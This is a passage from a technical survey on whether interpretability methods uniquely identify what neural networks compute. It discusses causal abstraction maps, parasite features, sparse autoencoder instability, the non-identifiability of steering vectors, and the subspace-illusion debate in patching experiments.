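They had less success with the algorithm that stores the first symbol. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The map could fit 1,000 training examples but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for such a large lookup table. Geiger and colleagues write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps the theorem describes, but that claim is true only for this algorithm.

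Sutter and colleagues got more striking results for indirect object identification, which they tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm uses one variable, whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, to choose between the two names. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The map itself probably learned the task. In the smallest random model, the map's training error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly.

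Simpler maps became sufficient as the largest model was trained. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, even before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. A linear map followed the model's performance most closely and came near 100% only at the end. This suggests that training made the relevant information easier to extract, which the eight-layer map alone could not have shown.

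In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each of two networks used because they had trained the networks to use them. One used the intermediate steps of "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", and the other used those of "Q and (P or R)", which is logically equivalent but has different steps.

| Steps trained into the network | Linear map, those steps | Linear map, the other steps | Non-linear map |
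|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference |
| Q and (P or R) | About 100% | About 65% | 100% for both |

Linear maps distinguished the algorithms, but non-linear maps did not. However, training had forced the network to store each intermediate variable in particular neurons, which guaranteed that a linear map could find it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether networks store variables this way without such training.

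### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers raised an earlier version of this problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, Hilary Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that if computing only means passing through states that can be mapped onto a program's states, then almost everything computes almost anything. Suppose a program goes through states P, Q and P, while a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 11 to 12 degrees. If we map 10 and 12 degrees to P and 11 to Q, the rock has run the program by this definition.

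David Chalmers replied that an implementation has to reproduce the program's causal structure. Each component of the program's state must be realised by its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in transitions that could have happened but didn't. The rock fails this test because the labels on its temperatures don't specify what it would have done with a different input.

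Interchange interventions test for this kind of structure, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The aligned network behaves as the algorithm would in every hypothetical case, and we can change each variable without disturbing the others. Chalmers's reply rules this out only if it also limits what can count as a part, because an unrestricted map can define parts that correspond to nothing simple in the network.

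Geiger and colleagues give a simple example of how odd such parts can be. In their circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit separately checks the second pair. Yet we can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, and with this recoding the circuit counts as an implementation of the two-step algorithm. But setting B₁ to 0 then requires a strange intervention, in which we change D₁ and also replace the rule that computes D₂.

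They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the recoding gives full control over the circuit's behaviour in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for interpretability without assumptions about how networks encode information. The two groups disagree partly about the word "implements", since both think an informative claim needs a restricted map.

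The restriction does not have to determine every coordinate. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, studied algorithms in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. They proved that we can recode each block in any invertible way, and rearrange the coordinates, without breaking any such abstraction, as long as we update the map to match. Any other recoding breaks at least one abstraction. Their counterexample mixes two variables much as the circuit above does, so that an intervention setting one of them to a constant becomes one that copies the other. A researcher therefore has to identify which block holds B₁, but not a unique set of axes within it.

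### Allowing only linear maps

The most common restriction is to linear maps. It identifies an algorithm only if the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly and no rival algorithm also passes with a linear map. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but they cite small recurrent networks that store information non-linearly. These networks encode a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of a vector and the symbol's identity by the vector's direction.

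Linear maps can also pass by accident, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes. For example, suppose an activation g is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 when it is a woman. Another activation, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1, and g has no effect on the verb.

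We define new coordinates z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g. A sentence about a man has coordinates (−1, 0), and one about a woman has (1, −2). If we copy z₁ from the woman's sentence into the man's, we get (1, 0). Converting back gives n = z₂ + z₁ = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The map makes gender appear to control the verb by connecting a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

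Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. These directions can be active in normal runs, unlike the dormant directions discussed in a later section. They also trained a map that made gender control the verb in a billion-parameter language model, and it worked on held-out sentences. But this algorithm is easy to rule out, because it predicts "the woman are", which the model doesn't produce in ordinary runs.

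Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable for the carried 1. If we replace that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations alone did not reliably produce this change, but adding a linear map on just two dimensions did. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a genuine case, where the subject's grammatical number controlled the verb, the two directions could be aligned.

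To test whether the model uses the two dimensions found with the map, they ablated them. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need these dimensions much for addition, although other components may have compensated for their loss, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

### Testing the map on new inputs

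The map in the proof is a lookup table, so we have no reason to expect it to work on other inputs. This suggests requiring the map to generalise. The identifying assumption is that the network stores the variable in the same way for new inputs as for the training examples, and that rival maps depend on details of the training examples.

The results depend heavily on how the test sentences differ from the training sentences. The perfect scores for random language models came from new sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align a random model, even with a non-linear map. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Researchers can apply the same test with new sentence templates or new kinds of symbols.

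Geiger and colleagues think generalisation is what makes an algorithm explanatory. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the same algorithm predicts that the child will succeed with arrows pointing up and down. Failure would suggest that the child had learned something narrower. But generalisation can't distinguish two algorithms if both of their maps work on the new inputs. The gender map also passed on new sentences, presumably because the directions it joined were stable.

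### Penalising complexity

We could instead prefer the simplest map that works. This identifies an algorithm if the maps for the network's real variables are simpler than those for spurious ones. Researchers faced the same choice with *probes*, small models trained to predict a variable from activations. Their proposals included controlling for how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, and measuring how briefly the probe and its errors can be described. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on an answer.

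Networks with random weights can serve as a control here, as they could for circuit searches. The eight-layer map for indirect objects fails this check. The control can show that a map is too powerful, but it doesn't determine how much extra accuracy would justify an extra layer.

Other methods restrict the map from the start. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes it before any test by keeping some of the network's activations and using each one directly as a variable. The agreement therefore can't come from learning the map, but the variables may not correspond to concepts people recognise. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A similar limit in both directions would block parasite features that depend on amplifying a small difference, but not those that a rotation can produce.

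### Using only what the network reads

Geiger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm will predict new behaviour best if its variables are "native to how the system works". One way to make this precise is to accept a map only if later parts of the network use the encoding it describes. The identifying assumption is then that the network's connections determine what counts as a variable.

We can check this from the weights of the hand-built network. The output depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum, which is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. The network therefore uses B₁ in almost exactly the form the map assigns it. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, nothing compares the two, so B₂ fails the same check.

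In a large model, so many components read from the residual stream that the weights alone rarely show whether a behaviour depends on a given direction. The gender direction, for instance, may have no effect on verbs but be needed for pronouns, so researchers have to test the behaviour they want to explain. They can move activations along the direction that separates the inputs, without moving them along the one that controls the output, and see whether the answer changes. They can also ablate the proposed variable during ordinary runs, as in the addition experiment. Geiger and colleagues don't define "native" exactly, and linear maps are at best a rough guide to it, because an encoding can be easy to read even if no later component reads it.

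## Are features and steering directions unique?

The search for an alignment map starts with a proposed algorithm. Many researchers instead look for features in a network's activations without deciding in advance what the features should mean. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem in *latent-variable models*, which explain observed data as a function of hidden variables. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of hidden variables usually fit the data equally well.

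### Why reconstruction does not fix the axes

Suppose that a layer has two activations, and that the network stores a text's sentiment, s, in one and its formality, f, in the other. A very positive text of neutral formality might have activations (5, 0). A researcher who doesn't know this trains an *autoencoder*, a model that converts activations into latent variables and back again with as little error as possible. It could learn s and f, but it could just as well learn the rotated variables

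a = 0.6s + 0.8f

b = −0.8s + 0.6f

For this text, a is 3 and b is −4. Converting back gives 3 × (0.6, 0.8) − 4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (5, 0), so the reconstruction is perfect, and the same is true for every other text. But someone who raises a by 1, expecting to change one concept, raises sentiment by 0.6 and formality by 0.8. Joshi and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any invertible transformation, because the decoder can undo it.

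Requiring the latent variables to be statistically independent fixes the axes if the variables are not normally distributed and the activations are a linear mixture of them. Independent component analysis is based on this result. Independence doesn't fix the axes if s and f are normally distributed with equal variance, because then a and b are also independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence is also not enough once the mixture can be non-linear.

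To see why, suppose we stretch each of two independent true variables until it is normally distributed, rotate the pair, then reverse the stretching. The new variables are also independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both of the originals. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a separate variable for each concept from unlabelled data, is similarly impossible without assumptions about the data or the model.

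### Kinds of identification

Under suitable assumptions, researchers can often prove that the learned variables match the true ones up to some ambiguity. Let c be the list of true variables and ĉ the list of learned variables.

| Identified up to | Relation between ĉ and c | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | ĉ = PDc, where D rescales each variable and P reorders them | Changing one concept by changing one learned variable |
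| Blocks | Variables may mix within a group, but not between groups | Finding or removing a whole group of related concepts |
| A linear map | ĉ = Lc for some invertible matrix L | Training a linear classifier for a concept |

In the example above, s = 0.6a − 0.8b, so a linear classifier can recover sentiment exactly from a and b, although neither is sentiment. But steering with a alone would also change formality. If sentiment and formality form a block, we can tell which subspace holds them, but we need more information to separate them.

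### How sparsity can identify a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at a time. The text with activations (5, 0) has one non-zero entry on the original axes and two on the rotated ones. If most texts express only one of the two concepts, the original axes therefore give sparser descriptions.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, and the decoder rebuilds x from the code:

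z = σ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here σ sets negative entries to zero, and the columns of W_d are the dictionary, one direction per feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where λ controls how much the model sacrifices accuracy for sparsity. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has dimensions, which makes uniqueness harder to guarantee.

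Sparsity does identify a dictionary under certain conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, considered two sparse autoencoders trained on the same distribution. They proved that the dictionaries and codes must nearly match, up to order and sign, if

- both models reconstruct the activations almost perfectly;
- features that occur in the same input, or in any two typical inputs, have directions that are close to perpendicular;
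- no two features always occur together;
- the sizes of the active entries vary freely.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for cases with more features than dimensions, provided each data point contains only a limited number of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that features can be fully recovered in the extreme case where almost every input contains at most one.

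These theorems assume that the network has a fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries uses two to describe a blue square, while one with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary gives sparser descriptions, so training favours it, even though colour and shape are separate variables in the network. The features that sparsity identifies therefore depend on how many entries the researcher allows.

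### Dictionaries change with size

Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in eight sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

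Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of several features. The researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. These decompositions are approximate, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions, but they suggest that a feature can look like a basic unit in one dictionary and a combination in another.

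### Dictionaries change with the random seed

Even with the size fixed, training can give different results from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% for a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a researcher who trained only one autoencoder would miss features that a second one would have found.

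Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones fired less often, and more of them responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

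The researchers suggest that some features are unstable because of the same kind of ambiguity as in the rotation example. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different runs spanned similar subspaces.

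This looks like identification up to blocks, with one very large block. The unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. We learn little about what a feature means from knowing that it lies somewhere in that subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, but automatically generated explanations of the features still scored well. Stability therefore passes a control that explanation scores fail, although it can't show that a feature is correct, since every run could make the same mistake.

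### Is this a failure of identification?

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even if the data identify the dictionary, because training may stop at a poor solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they found to the many local optima of the training objective. This would be a failure of estimation, as defined in the first section.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, provide evidence that such failures happen. They generated artificial activations from known dictionaries. With 3,072 equally common features, a standard sparse autoencoder found directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.37. Their method, which solves a separate optimisation problem to find the code for each input instead of using a single encoder, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings. So the data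 contained enough information to recover the dictionary even where the standard autoencoder failed.

On real activations from four vision and language models, the new method's dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds, about 18% above the average of six other methods. The features still depended on dictionary size. In a vision model, one golden retriever feature in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Better training can make the features more repeatable without settling how finely to divide concepts.

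Two autoencoders can also learn the same dictionary but activate different features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues proved that some dictionaries allow this even when the two encoders are equally accurate. In Pythia-160M, matched directions from two TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.81, but on a typical input only 40% of the features active in either run were active in both. The version of their own autoencoder that did best on artificial data had nearly perfect agreement between runs there, but less agreement than the TopK baseline on Pythia. They attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Another possible explanation is that real activations don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, for example because they are not sums of a few fixed directions.

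Tests with known concepts suggest that, in practice, sparse autoencoders identify concepts only up to a linear map. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models. Simple classifiers could recover every concept from the learned features, and most features were sensitive to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance.

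### Learning from what changes

A *sparse shift autoencoder* uses pairs of texts to get a stronger guarantee. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of one text describing a pretty, pink, round, matte picture frame and another describing an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Each text involves five concepts, counting the object itself, but only three change between the two.

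If the network stores concepts linearly, the difference between the two activation vectors is

δz = Aδc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts and the columns of A are the directions that store them. Concepts that stay the same drop out. The autoencoder has an encoder r and a decoder q, and training minimises the average of ‖δz − q(r(δz))‖² while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in r(δz).

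In the sentiment and formality example, suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in formality, and a third in both. On the true axes, the average number of non-zero entries is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33. On the rotated axes, a change in either concept alters both a and b, so the average is 2. A limit of 1.33 therefore rules out the rotation. If sentiment and formality always changed together, the average would be 2 on both sets of axes, and the limit couldn't distinguish between them. The pairs in which only one concept changes serve the same purpose as rainfall in the market example, which moved supply without moving demand.

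Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues proved that good reconstruction identifies the changing concepts up to a linear map if the concepts' directions are linearly independent and the changes are varied enough. With the limit on non-zero entries, the concepts are identified up to permutation and scaling if, for any two concepts, some pairs change one without the other, and if the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Each column of the decoder then gives a direction that changes only one concept.

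The guarantee depends on setting the limit to the true average number of changes, which a researcher would not normally know. The researchers also replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their sizes, because the count is hard to optimise. The method identifies whatever varies separately in the pairs, which may not match a human concept. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method will not separate them, as Joshi and colleagues note in their later paper on causal claims. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, sparse shift autoencoders were among the best unsupervised methods for finding the four known concepts, but classifiers trained on labels usually did better.

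### Directions that later layers ignore

A researcher with labeled prompts can compute a steering vector directly, without a dictionary. For formality, the usual method is to subtract the model's average activations on informal prompts from its average activations on formal ones. Adding the resulting vector, v, to the activations of new prompts makes the output more formal, but this does not establish that v is the model's representation of formality.

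Different steering vectors may have the same effect. Suppose a layer has three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and later layers use only h₁ and the sum h₂ + h₃. Adding v = (1, 0, 0) raises h₁ by 1. Adding v′ = (1, 5, −5) also raises h₁ by 1, and it leaves the sum unchanged because the 5 and −5 cancel. The two vectors therefore produce identical outputs on every prompt, although the angle between them is about 82 degrees.

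Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, made this argument for networks in general. Let o(h) be the logits that later layers compute from activations h, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to h. For a small steering strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If n is a direction with Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect. The same is true for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

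The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that later layers do not respond to on any prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. The shape of J does not guarantee that such a direction exists, because a language model has many more logits than activations in a layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to estimate how many of these directions there are by recording activations on 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. However, later layers could still respond to changes in the other directions, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check this.

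### Do the experiments show equivalence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the prediction directly in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 pairs of prompts. Then they added random directions perpendicular to v and used separate classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. They also compared v with a vector from another method, the direction in which the activations vary most.

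They measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The table gives the range of absolute values across the five traits.

| Comparison with v | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| v plus a perpendicular direction, average of 10 | 0.06–0.19 | 0.09–0.16 |
| v plus a perpendicular direction, average of 50 | 0.08–0.27 | 0.10–0.29 |
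| Vector from the other method | 0.07–0.23 | 0.01–0.25 |

Most of these differences are small. For sentiment in Llama, the two methods gave vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet d was only 0.19. But these figures compare steered outputs with each other, not with unsteered ones, so two vectors will get similar scores whether they steer equally well or both have little effect on the classifier. The directions added in the perpendicular tests had a length of 1, so they would have changed v very little if v was much longer.

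When the researchers varied the type of prompt, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached a d of about 0.7. They attribute this to the classifiers' greater variance on these traits. That explanation is doubtful because d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so noisier scores would normally make it smaller.

The logits provide the strongest evidence against equivalence. If later layers ignored the perpendicular directions, adding one would leave the logits unchanged. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Across both models and all five traits, adding the perpendicular direction moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering with v did.

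Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the change from the perpendicular direction was smaller than the change from replacing v with a random vector. This is expected, because replacing v both removes it and adds something else. For formality in Llama, v moved the logits by 119 and the perpendicular direction moved them by 64. Two perpendicular steps of those lengths cover a distance of √(119² + 64²), or about 135, which is close to the 137 measured for the replacement. The comparison is therefore not evidence that later layers ignore the perpendicular directions.

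Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support the more modest conclusion that a classifier's score for one trait does not identify a steering vector. A model's output can change in many ways while its formality score stays roughly the same. The vectors they tested do not meet their own definition of equivalence, which requires two vectors to produce the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength.

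### When the difference matters

If a direction really has no effect on later layers, the ambiguity doesn't affect steering. We could also remove the ambiguity by a convention, such as always choosing the shortest of the equivalent vectors, which is (1, 0, 0) in the three-activation example.

The choice between v and v′ matters if we use the vector for something other than steering. Researchers often detect a concept by taking the dot product of a vector with the activations. On activations (4, 2, 0), v gives 4 and v′ gives 14. On (0, 2, 0), v gives 0 and v′ gives 10, so using v′ we would detect a concept that we would judge absent using v. Researchers also try to remove a concept by deleting the component of the activations along a vector. Starting from (4, 2, 0), deleting the component along v reduces h₁ to 0, but deleting the component along v′ reduces it only to about 3.7. Two vectors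 that are interventionally equivalent for steering can therefore give very different results when used for detection or ablation. A successful steering experiment does not justify calling either one *the* representation of the concept.

The abstract of another version of the steering study, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, states that assumptions such as sparsity, or evidence from several environments, can make the vectors identifiable. In their full paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not test whether such constraints work.

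Measuring more than one trait would rule out some candidates. If a vector represents only sentiment, adding it should change sentiment and leave tense and subject area alone. Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of test on features from their autoencoders. Although most features correlated with a single concept, steering with one feature often changed several concepts.

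## Do artificial interventions show what a network normally does?

Steering, ablation and patching can all push a network into states that no ordinary prompt produces. The network's response shows what it would do in such a state. Researchers usually want to know how the network processes ordinary text, and they need a further assumption to infer that from its response in an artificial state.

### Relations that survive a change

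Econometricians have long asked whether a relation in their data would stay the same if another part of the economy changed. Trygve Haavelmo called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it would. (Many regard his 1944 work on the subject as the foundation of modern econometrics, according to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*.) He gave the example of a car. Tests on a flat, dry road could show exactly how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. But they wouldn't show how the engine works, and the relation could stop holding as soon as any part of the car changed, while the laws of friction would still hold.

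In the market from the first section, demand is autonomous with respect to supply. Its slope is −2 whether a harvest or a government order sets the price. The regression slope is not autonomous, because it changes from −0.5 when u and v are equally variable to −1.4 when the swings in supply double.

Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's *potential influence*, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its *factual influence*, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset comes from it. A factor that never varies can have a large potential influence and no factual influence. In the rice network, setting h₂ to 1 on a purchase of one kilogram lowers the price by 2, yet h₂ contributes nothing to the price of any purchase up to two kilograms. Interventions measure potential influence, so they can't show on their own what produces the network's ordinary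 behaviour.

A network's own equations are autonomous, since setting an activation doesn't change any weights. The simpler relations that researchers propose, such as a circuit that finds the name occurring only once, may not be. A speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* attributed a related sense of autonomy to Koopmans, in which economists can take a relation out of one model and insert it in another. Researchers test circuits similarly when they run them with the rest of the network ablated.

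### More than one way to set a variable

An intervention may have no definite effect if its description doesn't specify how to carry it out. Total cholesterol, for example, includes LDL and HDL cholesterol. Suppose LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Raising total cholesterol by 20 points then raises the risk if the increase is all LDL, and lowers it if the increase is all HDL. Causal inference researchers call this an *ambiguous manipulation*. A trial of one diet can measure that diet's effect reliably, but the result may not apply to a diet that raises total cholesterol in another way.

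Setting a high-level variable in a network can also be ambiguous. In the hand-built matching network, the alignment map assigns B₁ the value 0 whenever h₁ and h₂ differ. Suppose the second pair doesn't match, with h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0. In the algorithm, setting B₁ to 0 then gives yes. If we set B₁ to 0 in the network by making h₁ 1 and h₂ 0, y is 0 and the network outputs yes. If we make h₁ 5 instead and keep h₂ at 0, y is 4 and the network outputs no.

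For inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ is never 5. An interchange intervention avoids the problem here because it copies h₁ and h₂ together from a real run. In a trained network, researchers don't know in advance which activations to copy together, and a search for the right direction can produce states that never occur naturally.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a search can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y:

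h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network has a *disconnected* component, h₁, which it never uses, and a *dormant* component, h₂, which could change the output but is always 0. The signal reaches the output through h₃.

We now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, using 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The activations' component along v is 1/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run. To replace the first with the second, we add (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base activations.

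| What we patch | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction v | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching along v works as well as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ has any effect when patched alone. The disconnected activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the dormant activation, which changes the output.

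Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small's indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They ran one search over the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another over the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP maps its hidden activations to 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are disconnected from the residual stream.

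The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' logits, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the patch reversed the average preference. The connected part of the residual stream direction is the part that the three name mover heads use to decide where to attend.

| What they patched | Reduction in gap | Answers switched |
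|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a successful search is poor evidence that the MLP has learned anything about names. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

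They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL, and patching along them made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that this kind of patch is closely related to a method for editing facts by changing an MLP's weights. An edit may therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. It still serves its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success doesn't show where the fact is stored.

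### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that distributed alignment search, which their group had developed, reveals how networks distribute information across activations.

They begin with the check that removes a direction's disconnected part. Applied to h₃, the genuine direction in the copying network, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If we rescale this remaining part to length 1, as the definition of patching a direction requires, patching along it gives the expected output of 5. Without rescaling, the output is 1.8, and the check seems to reject the right answer. Even with rescaling, the check fails in this network because the connected part of v points the same way as that of h₃, so it also gives 5. In GPT-2 the connected part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions, which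 makes the check more informative.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the search failed to find structure because it switches 4% of answers here, compared with about 70% in the residual stream. They add that a large percentage reduction in the gap can be trivial when the gap is tiny, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the average gap here is about 3.5, and reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

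The reply is stronger on factual recall, where each search for a direction used a single pair of facts and was evaluated on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction found this way only has to produce the source's answer for that pair, and would probably fail on other facts.

They also offer another reading of the copying network. Let s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then

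y = √2·s − √2·d + h₃

On every ordinary input this is x − x + x. So the network has either one path that carries the signal and one dormant unit, or three paths, two of which cancel. The two accounts are interventionally equivalent because they describe the same function in different coordinates, as the refund and split accounts of the rice network do. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP in GPT-2 might contain signals that cancel. They think it unlikely, because near-exact cancellation should be rare and because their argument would imply such signals in one MLP after another. They also assume that heads and MLPs are natural units of explanation, and concede that the word "illusory" is harder to defend without that assumption.

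Patching the whole MLP shifts the answer slightly the opposite way. The direction in the MLP can influence the answer, but this MLP does not normally determine which name GPT-2 outputs.

### Activations outside the normal range

Patching individual neurons can also create unnatural states. Suppose we run the rice network on four kilograms, where h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 2, but copy h₁ from a run on one kilogram. Now h₁ is 1 and h₂ is still 2. Both values occur in ordinary runs, but never together, and the network outputs a price of −1 coin.

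*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers patch individual coordinates between enough pairs of inputs, some patched states will fall outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the paper's experiments, three common methods all moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding an average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a learned alignment map.

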